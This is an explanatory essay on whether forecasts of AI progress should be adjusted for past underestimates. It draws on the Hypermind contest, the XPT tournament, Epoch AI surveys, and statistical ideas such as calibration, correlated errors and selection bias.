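# Whether Forecasters Should Now Adjust for Past Underestimation of AI Progress

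## What would it mean to adjust an AI forecast for past misses?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, usually with probabilities. Policymakers, investors and safety researchers use them to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Since about 2021, several organised forecasts have been too low, some by wide margins, and forecasters now disagree about whether to raise their new numbers to compensate. They disagree partly about AI and partly about how anyone should learn from a series of errors.

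Suppose a panel forecasts that a year from now, the best AI system will score 60% on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. The panel's last few forecasts of this kind were each about ten points too low, which is a reason to raise this one to 70%. But the panel's members also know their record and may have already adjusted for it. If they first thought of 50% and raised it to 60% for that reason, adding another ten points would correct for the same misses twice.

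Real panels face this choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the institute began in 2025. Late that year the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% before the institute published the survey results. A reader then pointed out that the benchmark held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five and the forecast for 2026 implied about two, so the panel missed by about three problems.

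### What a forecast contains

A full forecast assigns probabilities to many possible outcomes, and published reports give a few points from that distribution. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For a group, "the median forecast" usually means the middle member's answer. An interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In the same LEAP round, the median expert gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies' valuation per employee in 2026 would be $13 million or less, and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. The remaining 50% falls between those values, so $13–21 million is a 50% interval.

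For events, forecasters give a probability by a date, and the headline date can be misleading if it is conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These products are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Anyone who proposes to "move the forecast earlier" has to say which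 of these numbers should change.

### How to measure a miss

For a score, the simplest measure of error is the outcome minus the median forecast. A positive error means the forecast underpredicted progress, and a negative error means it overpredicted. The research group Epoch AI found both in a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the best system reached 82%, an error of +20 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, an error of −7 points. Ratios suit quantities that multiply from year to year, such as revenue. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much.

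Measuring a miss in points or ratios doesn't show how surprised the forecaster should be. A 20-point miss is unremarkable if the forecaster's interval ran 30 points either way, but very bad if it ran only 5. A better measure is the outcome's percentile in the forecaster's own distribution. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor who in 2022 forecast the best scores a year ahead on two benchmarks, MATH (contest mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The MATH result landed at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Both are close to the middle, where a good forecaster's outcomes often fall. A string of outcomes at or above the 95th percentile would suggest that a forecaster was underestimating progress.

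When a forecast gives a date, its error can be measured in years or by the probability the forecaster had put on what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the generalist forecasters in a 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and the subject experts 8.6%. Early arrivals enter a record of date forecasts before late ones do, which matters when the record is young. If someone forecasts a milestone for 2050, its arrival in any earlier year would show that the date was too late, but nobody can show that the date was too early until 2050 has passed.

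Yes-or-no forecasts are harder to judge one at a time, because an event given a 30% chance can happen without the forecast having been a bad one. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI's analysis includes three such questions, each on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in a given area during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Epoch AI counts the 30% as an underestimate, which is fair as a description, but events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Even if the three questions had been unrelated, a forecaster with exactly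 the right probabilities would have seen all three ratings rise about 12% of the time.

### Biased, too narrow, or both

Bias is an average error that stays consistently above or consistently below zero over many questions. *Analysing Forecasting Bias* (Cook, 2016) describes two ways to look for it, taking the mean error of a set of forecasts or running a formal statistical test. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines forecasts as calibrated if events given probability *p* happen with frequency *p*. For example, an 80% interval should contain the outcome four times in five.

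A forecaster can fail on either count or both. In the invented example below, three forecasters each answer five benchmark questions with a median and an 80% interval.

| Forecaster | Errors (points) | Average error | Stated 80% interval | Outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | +8, +12, +9, +11, +10 | +10 | ±20 | 5 of 5 |
| Too narrow | −20, +18, −15, +17, 0 | 0 | ±5 | 1 of 5 |
| Biased and too narrow | +20, +2, +18, −3, +13 | +10 | ±5 | 2 of 5 |

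The textbook chapter *Residual diagnostics* gives the standard correction for bias: if past errors average *m*, add *m* to every forecast. For the forecaster who is only biased, this leaves no error larger than 2 points. For the one whose intervals are also too narrow, adding 10 changes the errors to +10, −8, +8, −13 and +3, so only one outcome in five falls inside the ±5 interval. That forecaster must also double the interval to ±10 to contain four of the five. Widening the interval without shifting the forecasts could also contain four, but it would take ±18, which makes the forecast much vaguer. All of these corrections are fitted to the same five questions they are tested on, so they would do worse on new ones.

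Wider forecasts are less informative, so statisticians do not simply tell forecasters to widen everything. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend the most concentrated forecasts that are still calibrated. Their main diagnostic plots how often outcomes fell at each percentile of their forecasts. The plot is flat if the forecasts are calibrated, slopes if they are biased, and piles up at both ends if they are too narrow. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe a score for Covid-19 forecasts that similarly separates bias from width, with one part for the width of the interval and separate penalties for overprediction and underprediction.

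A plot can look flat even when every forecast behind it is flawed. Gneiting and his co-authors discuss an imaginary head forecaster who hands each job at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts run too high, another's run too low, and the third's are too wide, yet the pooled record looks almost perfect. Something similar may have happened in AI. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that the experts got the overall pace "just right", but AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* finds that AI had moved faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games.

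### Four responses to a run of misses

The panel with the 60% forecast can shift its median, widen its distribution, change its method, or leave the forecast alone. Shifting and widening are easy to confuse because both make a very high score look more likely. Say the panel's forecast is bell-shaped, with about two-thirds of the probability within 8 points of 60%.

| Response | Median | Two-thirds range | Chance of 50% or less | Chance of 80% or more |
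|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 60% | ±8 | 11% | 0.6% |
| Shift the median | 70% | ±8 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Widen the distribution | 60% | ±16 | 27% | 11% |

Shifting the forecast up by ten points and doubling its width give the same chance of a score of 80% or more. But shifting nearly rules out a low score, while widening makes one more likely. Which adjustment is right depends on whether the past errors were all in the same direction or just large.

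Changing the method means finding out why the forecasts were low. Epoch AI read the written reasons behind the Cybench forecasts and suspects two causes. Some respondents remarked only that the benchmark looked hard and did not continue the existing trend. Others overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores on a hacking test. A panel that overlooks trends could start from trend extrapolation, which assumes the recent rate of change will continue. Its median forecast would probably rise, but the size of the increase would be based on data from that benchmark, whereas a flat ten-point increase would be based on past misses on other benchmarks. The forecasting software can also be a cause. Lifland, who took part in a 2021 forecasting contest, noted that its interface limited how wide an interval he could enter on some questions, a problem that calls for better software.

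Forecasters can also consider a miss and decide to leave the forecast unchanged. Epoch AI thinks forecasters as a group should not update much on the SWE-bench overprediction, because their arguments were broadly sound and the shortfall might have been chance. A panel that would accept those reasons for not adjusting after a 7-point overprediction should be willing to accept them after a 7-point underprediction.

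### Whose forecast?

A record of errors belongs to whoever made them, and the people who forecast AI are a mixed company.

Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record, usually on geopolitical questions, though people also use the word loosely for anyone with a good track record, as Lifland remarked when someone applied it to him. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and may know a lot about AI systems but have no record as forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, stresses this weakness. The 2022 tournament, known as the XPT, compared the two groups. They were almost equally accurate across its 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, but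 the superforecasters had expected clearly less progress on AI benchmarks than the domain experts had.

Crowd platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold combine the answers of many volunteers and use scoring rules or market prices to reward accuracy. Sarma and colleagues judge them well calibrated on well-specified short-term questions but much less so on distant ones, where a bettor's money stays tied up for years. Modelling groups such as Epoch AI, the evaluation organisation METR and the AI Futures Project base their forecasts on measured trends in computing power and performance. Readers can inspect their assumptions, but in some models a modest change to one assumption shifts the forecast by decades.

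Leaders of AI companies also make forecasts, and they usually predict the fastest progress. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts predict much slower progress than such leaders do. The leaders have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but they also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Past underestimates by superforecasters are no reason to move Amodei's date earlier.

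There are roughly four positions on what to do about the misses so far. Some would correct upward and answer the opening question with something nearer 70%. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that experts had been surprised repeatedly and would be again, mainly because they expected too little spending on training. Others would correct only in some domains, which fits the finding in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks in particular. A third group assumes that forecasters have already adjusted. They can point to the 2025 survey, where the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The rest distrust so small a record. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, lists it as a basic principle that judging a forecasting method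 takes a large sample of errors.

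## How badly did forecasters underestimate AI progress?

The argument over corrections started with forecasts from 2021 and 2022. Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a prize contest in 2021 and registered his own forecasts in 2022. That same year, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put similar questions to a larger panel. These forecasts all predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Forecasts from late 2024 on, such as those in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, are a separate record.

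### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU and two vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests how well it classifies images altered to fool it. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes across the four dates, with more for the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark.

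The first results came in ten months later.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error (points) | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The forecasters had expected progress on MATH to accelerate, with scores reaching 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI systems reached roughly the 2025 figure in ten months, rather than the almost four years the forecasters had expected. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, and thought most machine learning researchers would have predicted lower scores than he did.

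The Hypermind forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and there were reasons to expect slow progress. The best system scored about 7% when the benchmark appeared in early 2021, and Planned Obsolescence quotes the benchmark's creators as finding that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They thought substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. But few people had yet tried the benchmark, which is a reason for a wide forecast. A jump also had a precedent, since scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

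The jump came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, and Google had it attempt each problem many times. Taking the most common answer added almost 17 points. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But a later release would have delayed the underestimate more than it reduced it, because forecasters had originally predicted 21% for 2023 and the result that year was 69.6%.

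Steinhardt had evidence against blaming the underestimates on carelessness due to small prizes or on Hypermind's software, which capped the width of some forecasts. The MATH result was even further outside Lifland's personal forecast than outside the crowd's, and Lifland thought it 90% likely that the score would still have exceeded his 95th percentile with better software, though he thought the cap might explain the miss on MMLU. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety had no cap on width, and the mid-2022 score fell at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

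### The 2023 round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained them in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He spent an hour on them with his research group. Scores on MATH had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85% if that trend continued. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the technical improvements that someone could plausibly make to Minerva gave 71% again. He also allowed a 12% chance of a year without significant progress.

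One of his considerations was that he had underestimated progress before, "so should potentially adjust upwards". His first combined median was 71%, the same as the two estimates had given. If he adjusted upwards for his past misses at all, the adjustment only offset the chance of a year without progress. He then raised his forecast to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%.

| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
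|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, as of July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. He was 3 points too high on one benchmark and 4 too low on the other, and adding ten points for past misses would have made both forecasts worse. Since 2021 he had moved from an informal impression to an explicit estimate, and he had Minerva's result to start from. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt also checks his reasoning. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH had happened, though he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He also notes that two questions are a very small sample. Metaculus had made similar forecasts and did slightly better.

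The Hypermind forecasters could revise their forecasts until mid-August 2022, when they already knew about the first year's misses. The MATH result fell within their forecast distribution, but the MMLU result again fell far outside it. This second miss is harder to excuse. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, and Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics subjects, which made up a third of the total. Steinhardt had pointed out in July that using the better model for each part would already give 74.2%, more than Hypermind's median for a year later. In a reply to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, someone who had taken part in both Hypermind and the XPT suggested that Hypermind's traders were less well informed, and suspected that the site's display of current scores had pulled their forecasts down.

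### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Its main subject was the risk of human catastrophe from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The AI benchmarks were among the short-term questions that could be used to check accuracy. Participants first forecast alone, then joined separate groups of superforecasters and experts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). The organisers later merged these into mixed groups, which debated the questions again before everyone submitted new forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither superforecasters nor experts had materially changed the other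 group's views on the catastrophic risks.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the actual results on four measures of AI progress. One of the four, QuALITY, is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
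| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. A forecaster with perfect distributions would average 50%, so that is the fair comparison. If so, the real scores fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions, and the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts'. The experts underestimated the benchmark scores, but not badly, and the QuALITY score was close to the middle of their distribution. The Mathematical Olympiad was a much bigger surprise to both groups.

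Minerva surprised many superforecasters here too. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50% by the end of June 2022. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* attributes this to the superforecasters' failure to predict Minerva, but adds that they may simply have run short of time. The experts may have done better because they heard about Minerva before submitting their first answers. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially but still gave the actual result less than a 10% chance.

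Participants had also been told about the earlier misses. One of them described Steinhardt's contest to the others, gave the figures of 12.7% and 50.3%, and concluded: "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The panel's forecasts were still too low on all four measures. Such a warning shows which way to adjust a forecast but not by how much. Steinhardt had not ignored the earlier misses, but his own forecast for MATH in 2024 was probably too low as well, a year after he had done well on the same benchmark. His median was 80.7%, almost identical to the experts' 80%, and the result was well above the experts' median.

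Discussion among the participants did not always improve their forecasts. After talking to others, the experts greatly lowered their estimates of what the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. Both groups ended at roughly $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If so, the experts' first estimates were better than their final ones.

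### Why simple rules did as well as people

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual XPT forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

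The 38 questions were not only about AI, so the results don't show that AI forecasters should just have extended the trend. Many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and a mechanical rule is hard to beat on such questions. A person who gives a 5% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores slightly worse than a rule that gives it 0%. Participants also lost accuracy by expecting too much progress in climate technology. On AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have been very inaccurate. It would have kept the MATH score at 50.3%, when the score actually rose by 19 points in a year.

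Steinhardt's figures from 2022 show that trend extrapolation would have done better on some AI benchmarks than on others. On 29 June 2022 the MATH trend was almost flat, and extending it would have given a score of about 7% a year later. By the next day, the same method would have given 85%. The actual score was 69.6%, so the forecast would have been far too low or 15 points too high, depending on the day it was made. MMLU scores had risen more steadily, by about 1.2 points a month. Extending that rate to June 2023 gives 82% if we start from Chinchilla's 67.5%, or 89% if we start from the 74.2% that Chinchilla and Minerva could have reached together. The actual score was 86.4%, so either forecast would have been much more accurate than the Hypermind crowd's.

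Pooling the questions also hides how much better the experts did on AI progress, where they gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The AI questions deserve more weight when deciding whose AI forecasts to trust, even though there are only a few.

### Direction, size and width

The direction of the errors is fairly consistent. Across ten comparisons of Hypermind and XPT forecasts with results, AI progress was faster than forecast in nine. The exception was adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures resistance to attack more than general ability. Six of the nine involved just two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The direction also varied by forecaster and subject. Steinhardt's two forecasts for 2023 missed in opposite directions, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found no overall bias when it pooled Metaculus's AI questions.

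The record is much less useful for deciding how large an adjustment should be. Hypermind's four errors in 2022 ranged from −4 to +38 points and averaged 11.6. Adding that average to the median forecasts for 2023 would have raised the MMLU forecast from 72.5% to 84.1%, only 2 points below the result. But it would also have raised the MATH forecast from 64.1% to 75.7%, turning an underprediction of 5.5 points into an overprediction of 6.1. Correcting each benchmark by its own past error would have been worse still, because adding 37.6 points to the MATH forecast gives a score above 100%.

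The forecasters' intervals were too narrow. Over the two rounds, three of Hypermind's six results fell outside the 90% intervals, when fewer than one would be expected to. The software explains some of this, but the XPT's experts also seem to have set their intervals too narrow. Their median for MATH in 2024 was nearly the same as Steinhardt's, but their 95th percentile was a score of 95%, while his was 97.5%. He attributes the difference mainly to practice, since most new forecasters make their intervals too narrow.

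All three results that fell outside Hypermind's intervals were above them, so its forecasts were probably too low as well as too narrow. A higher median would have helped on MMLU, where scores had climbed steadily and the forecasts were well below them two years running. It would not have been enough on MATH in 2022, where even the 11.6-point increase would have produced a forecast of only 24%, less than half the actual score. Forecasters there needed to give substantial probability to a sudden jump, while still allowing that the score might stay near 7%, as it did until the last day.

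## How many independent surprises does the record contain?

The simplest argument for a correction is that AI did better than the median forecast in nine of the ten comparisons from the early record. If the forecasters had been unbiased and the ten results independent, the chance of AI beating the median at least nine times would have been only about 1%. The forecasters therefore look biased, and if they are, their next forecasts will probably be too low as well.

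But the results may not be independent. If a weather forecaster predicts a dry day in ten neighbouring towns and one storm soaks them all, the forecaster has ten wrong forecasts on record but misjudged only one storm. The unexpected success of large language models may have had a similar effect on AI forecasts, because it raised scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension at about the same time.

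### Counting correlated errors

A correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. The average of *n* independent errors, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent errors that would be equally informative:

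effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives this formula for a decision-maker who consults several experts with overlapping information. With an assumed correlation of 0.7, four benchmarks are worth 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3, independent ones. Ten would be worth only about 1.4, and no number of them could be worth more than 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. With a correlation of 0.3, the original four would be worth 2.1.

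Economic forecasting has enough data to estimate the correlation. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied a quarterly survey of American forecasters that began in 1968 and has averaged 38 participants. They estimate that errors in one-quarter-ahead forecasts have a correlation between participants of 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. By the formula, the 38 forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.7 on inflation. One reason is that forecasters tend to overpredict growth together when a recession begins. The same formula applies to the AI record, although there one group answers many questions, rather than many people answering one.

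The 0.7 figure for AI benchmarks is only an assumption. The nearest evidence is about AI models' scores, not forecasters' errors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so a model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on the others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 79% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts that share at 90% for five benchmarks, though one coding test had almost no correlation with a harder version of MMLU.

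Forecast errors could be much less correlated than scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A forecaster who expects this general improvement will be wrong only about the remaining variation, which may differ from one benchmark to another. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 are a small example. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH. Yet Steinhardt's forecast was too low for one benchmark and too high for the other.

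Forecasters can also discount errors too much for sharing a cause. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy, its errors share a cause, but nobody would discount them for that, because the cause is the bias itself. The correlation in the formula should therefore cover only what the errors share beyond the forecaster's usual habits, such as an invention that nobody expected. A bias and a shared surprise can be hard to separate. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland attributes his misses on both MATH and MMLU to underestimating the easy improvements that researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. This is a bias if he would make the same mistake about the next wave of interest, but it is closer to one surprise that affected two benchmarks if the mistake was particular to GPT-3.

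### A Bayesian test for bias

A hypothetical forecaster is either unbiased, with results exceeding their median half the time, or biased, with results exceeding it 80% of the time. We start out thinking the two equally likely. Each independent result above the median then multiplies the odds of bias by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Four such results multiply the odds by about 6.6, which raises the probability of bias from 50% to 87%.

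If a single cause pushed all four scores up, only the first result counts as evidence of bias. The other three would have followed whether or not the forecasters were biased, so the odds of bias rise only to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%.

| Independent results above the median | Probability of bias | Chance that the next independent result is above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 62% | 68% |
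| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 80% | 74% |
| 4 | 87% | 76% |

The last column changes much less than the middle one. Whether the record contains one surprise or four matters a lot for judging whether the forecasters are biased, but not much for predicting the direction of the next miss. Most of the 76% comes from the starting assumptions, which already gave 65%.

The test also depends on the size of the bias, because a handful of questions can reveal only a severe one. If results exceed the biased forecaster's median only 60% of the time, even four independent misses raise the probability of bias to just 67%.

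A result below the median multiplies the odds of bias by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which cancels about two results above it. In the first year of the Hypermind contest, three results were above the forecast and one, on adversarial CIFAR-10, was below. Even if all four were independent, they would raise the probability of bias only to 62%, the same as a single result above the forecast.

### Where the dependence comes from

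The four XPT results all test forecasts that the same people made in the same few months of 2022. The three low forecasts for MATH, from Lifland, the Hypermind contest and Samotsvety, also have people in common, since Lifland competed in the contest and belonged to Samotsvety.

The subjects also overlap. Forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus, Steinhardt and the XPT all covered MATH and MMLU. The Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test of the competition mathematics in MATH, and MMLU includes mathematics exams, so a better method for solving mathematics problems would affect three of the four XPT questions.

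When forecasts cover overlapping periods, one surprise can also be counted several times. The record score on a benchmark can only rise, so one jump can make the forecasts for several later dates too low. Minerva's result on MATH exceeded Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Someone who scored those forecasts each June would record three misses, although all three came from failing to foresee one model.

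Forecasters also rely on the same public information. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model experts as people who weigh a shared set of facts, each in their own way and with some random error. The correlation among those facts is central to how far the experts agree. In AI, the facts are mostly published scores and new models, which tend to move together. Forecasters read each other's work too, as Steinhardt and some of the XPT participants did.

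Runs of overprediction can also have a common cause. Metaculus forecasters expected too much progress on several questions about computing hardware. Javier Prieto, who analysed those forecasts for Open Philanthropy, thinks the biggest of these misses came from a spike in the price of graphics chips, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds no obvious common cause for the biggest surprises across all categories. Critics of a correction therefore cannot assume that every set of misses has a common cause.

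Two or three independent surprises is a reasonable guess for the early record. One seems too low, because DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record in 2022 without Minerva's methods, and Olympiad gold came three years after Minerva. Ten is clearly too high. In the example, two or three surprises would put the probability of bias between 72% and 80%, before accounting for the result that fell short.

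### Which questions get into the record

The analysis so far assumes that the questions are a fair sample. They may not be, and the problem is clearest for questions about dates. Charles Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions about when an AI development would happen. Seven had been settled, six of them earlier than the median forecast. But these questions are settled sooner when the development arrives early, so early arrivals are probably overrepresented among the seven.

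To allow for that, Dillon went back to all 41 questions and asked how many developments the forecasters had expected by then. They had given 11 developments at least a 25% chance of having happened, and the probabilities imply that about six or more should have. Four had, or five counting one disputed case. Of the other 30, which the forecasters had thought less likely, three had happened. The full set suggests, if anything, that forecasters had expected developments too soon. The XPT's Olympiad question has the same problem as the seven settled ones. It entered the record in 2025 because gold came early, while the tournament's question about the arrival of advanced AI remains open.

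The choice of topics also affects the record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that forecasting platforms favour subjects that competitive forecasters find interesting. For AI, these include new benchmarks on which current systems do badly. Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. The best score was then 6.9% and could not fall, so Hypermind's forecast of 12.7% could have been at most 6 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. For such benchmarks, average errors in points will make forecasts look too low even if the medians are right. Counting how many results fall above and below the median avoids this problem.

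Correlated questions can make a forecaster look skilled as well as biased. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical forecaster in 2023 who predicts American politics in 2025 by guessing the winner of the presidential election and basing every other answer on that guess. If the election is a toss-up, this person has an even chance of doing very well on the whole set. Similarly, someone who bet on language models in 2021 would have looked right about MATH, MMLU and much else because of one good judgement.

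People also repeat dramatic misses, such as the one on MATH, more than dull ones, such as the small overprediction on adversarial CIFAR-10. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post wrote that it had made them more worried about AI than any other post on the forum that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason". If someone picks four examples because AI beat the forecast, all four results will be above the median forecast whether or not the forecasters were biased, so the examples should not change the odds of bias.

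The remedy is to count every question in a set. Dillon found that of 16 questions with numerical answers, eight resolved in the direction of faster or riskier progress than forecast and eight in the direction of slower or safer progress. Forecasters also expected about 17 of 41 developments to happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dillon nevertheless called this weak evidence of overprediction, because a slowdown in AI would affect many questions at once. Anyone who discounts the XPT's four misses because they are correlated has to discount this result too.

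### An exchange about human-level AI

Dillon's analysis came up in a 2022 forum exchange about what the benchmark misses meant for longer-term forecasts. A reader of Lifland's retrospective argued that since progress seemed to have outpaced all the forecasts, people should expect human-level AI sooner. Lifland replied that they should not "update too strongly on these few data points". He cited Dillon's finding that Metaculus forecasters had, if anything, expected too much progress. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to outweigh that finding.

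Lifland had still changed his own forecast, partly because of the MATH result. He had previously given roughly even odds of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, by 2060. By the time of the exchange, his median was about 2050, and he had raised his probability for 2036 from about 10% to about 20%. The reader seems to have missed this change, and asked why his median was still 40 years away. Anyone who moved Lifland's 2050 date earlier because of MATH would have counted the same surprise twice.

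The two were partly arguing about different things. A single surprise is weak evidence that forecasters are biased, but it can be strong evidence about AI. The MATH result made Lifland somewhat less sceptical that larger versions of existing language models would lead to general AI. That update depends on how a mathematics benchmark relates to human-level AI, not on how many other forecasts the same models proved wrong. Lifland admitted that he had no clear model of this relationship and that his adjustments felt "very brittle".

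After AI progress on the MATH benchmark exceeded forecasts, Lifland moved his median date for AI winning Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033. AI systems reached it in 2025, so even a 14-year adjustment was too small. But the Olympiad, like MATH, tests competition mathematics, so this result is better evidence about AI progress in that subject than about the date of human-level AI.

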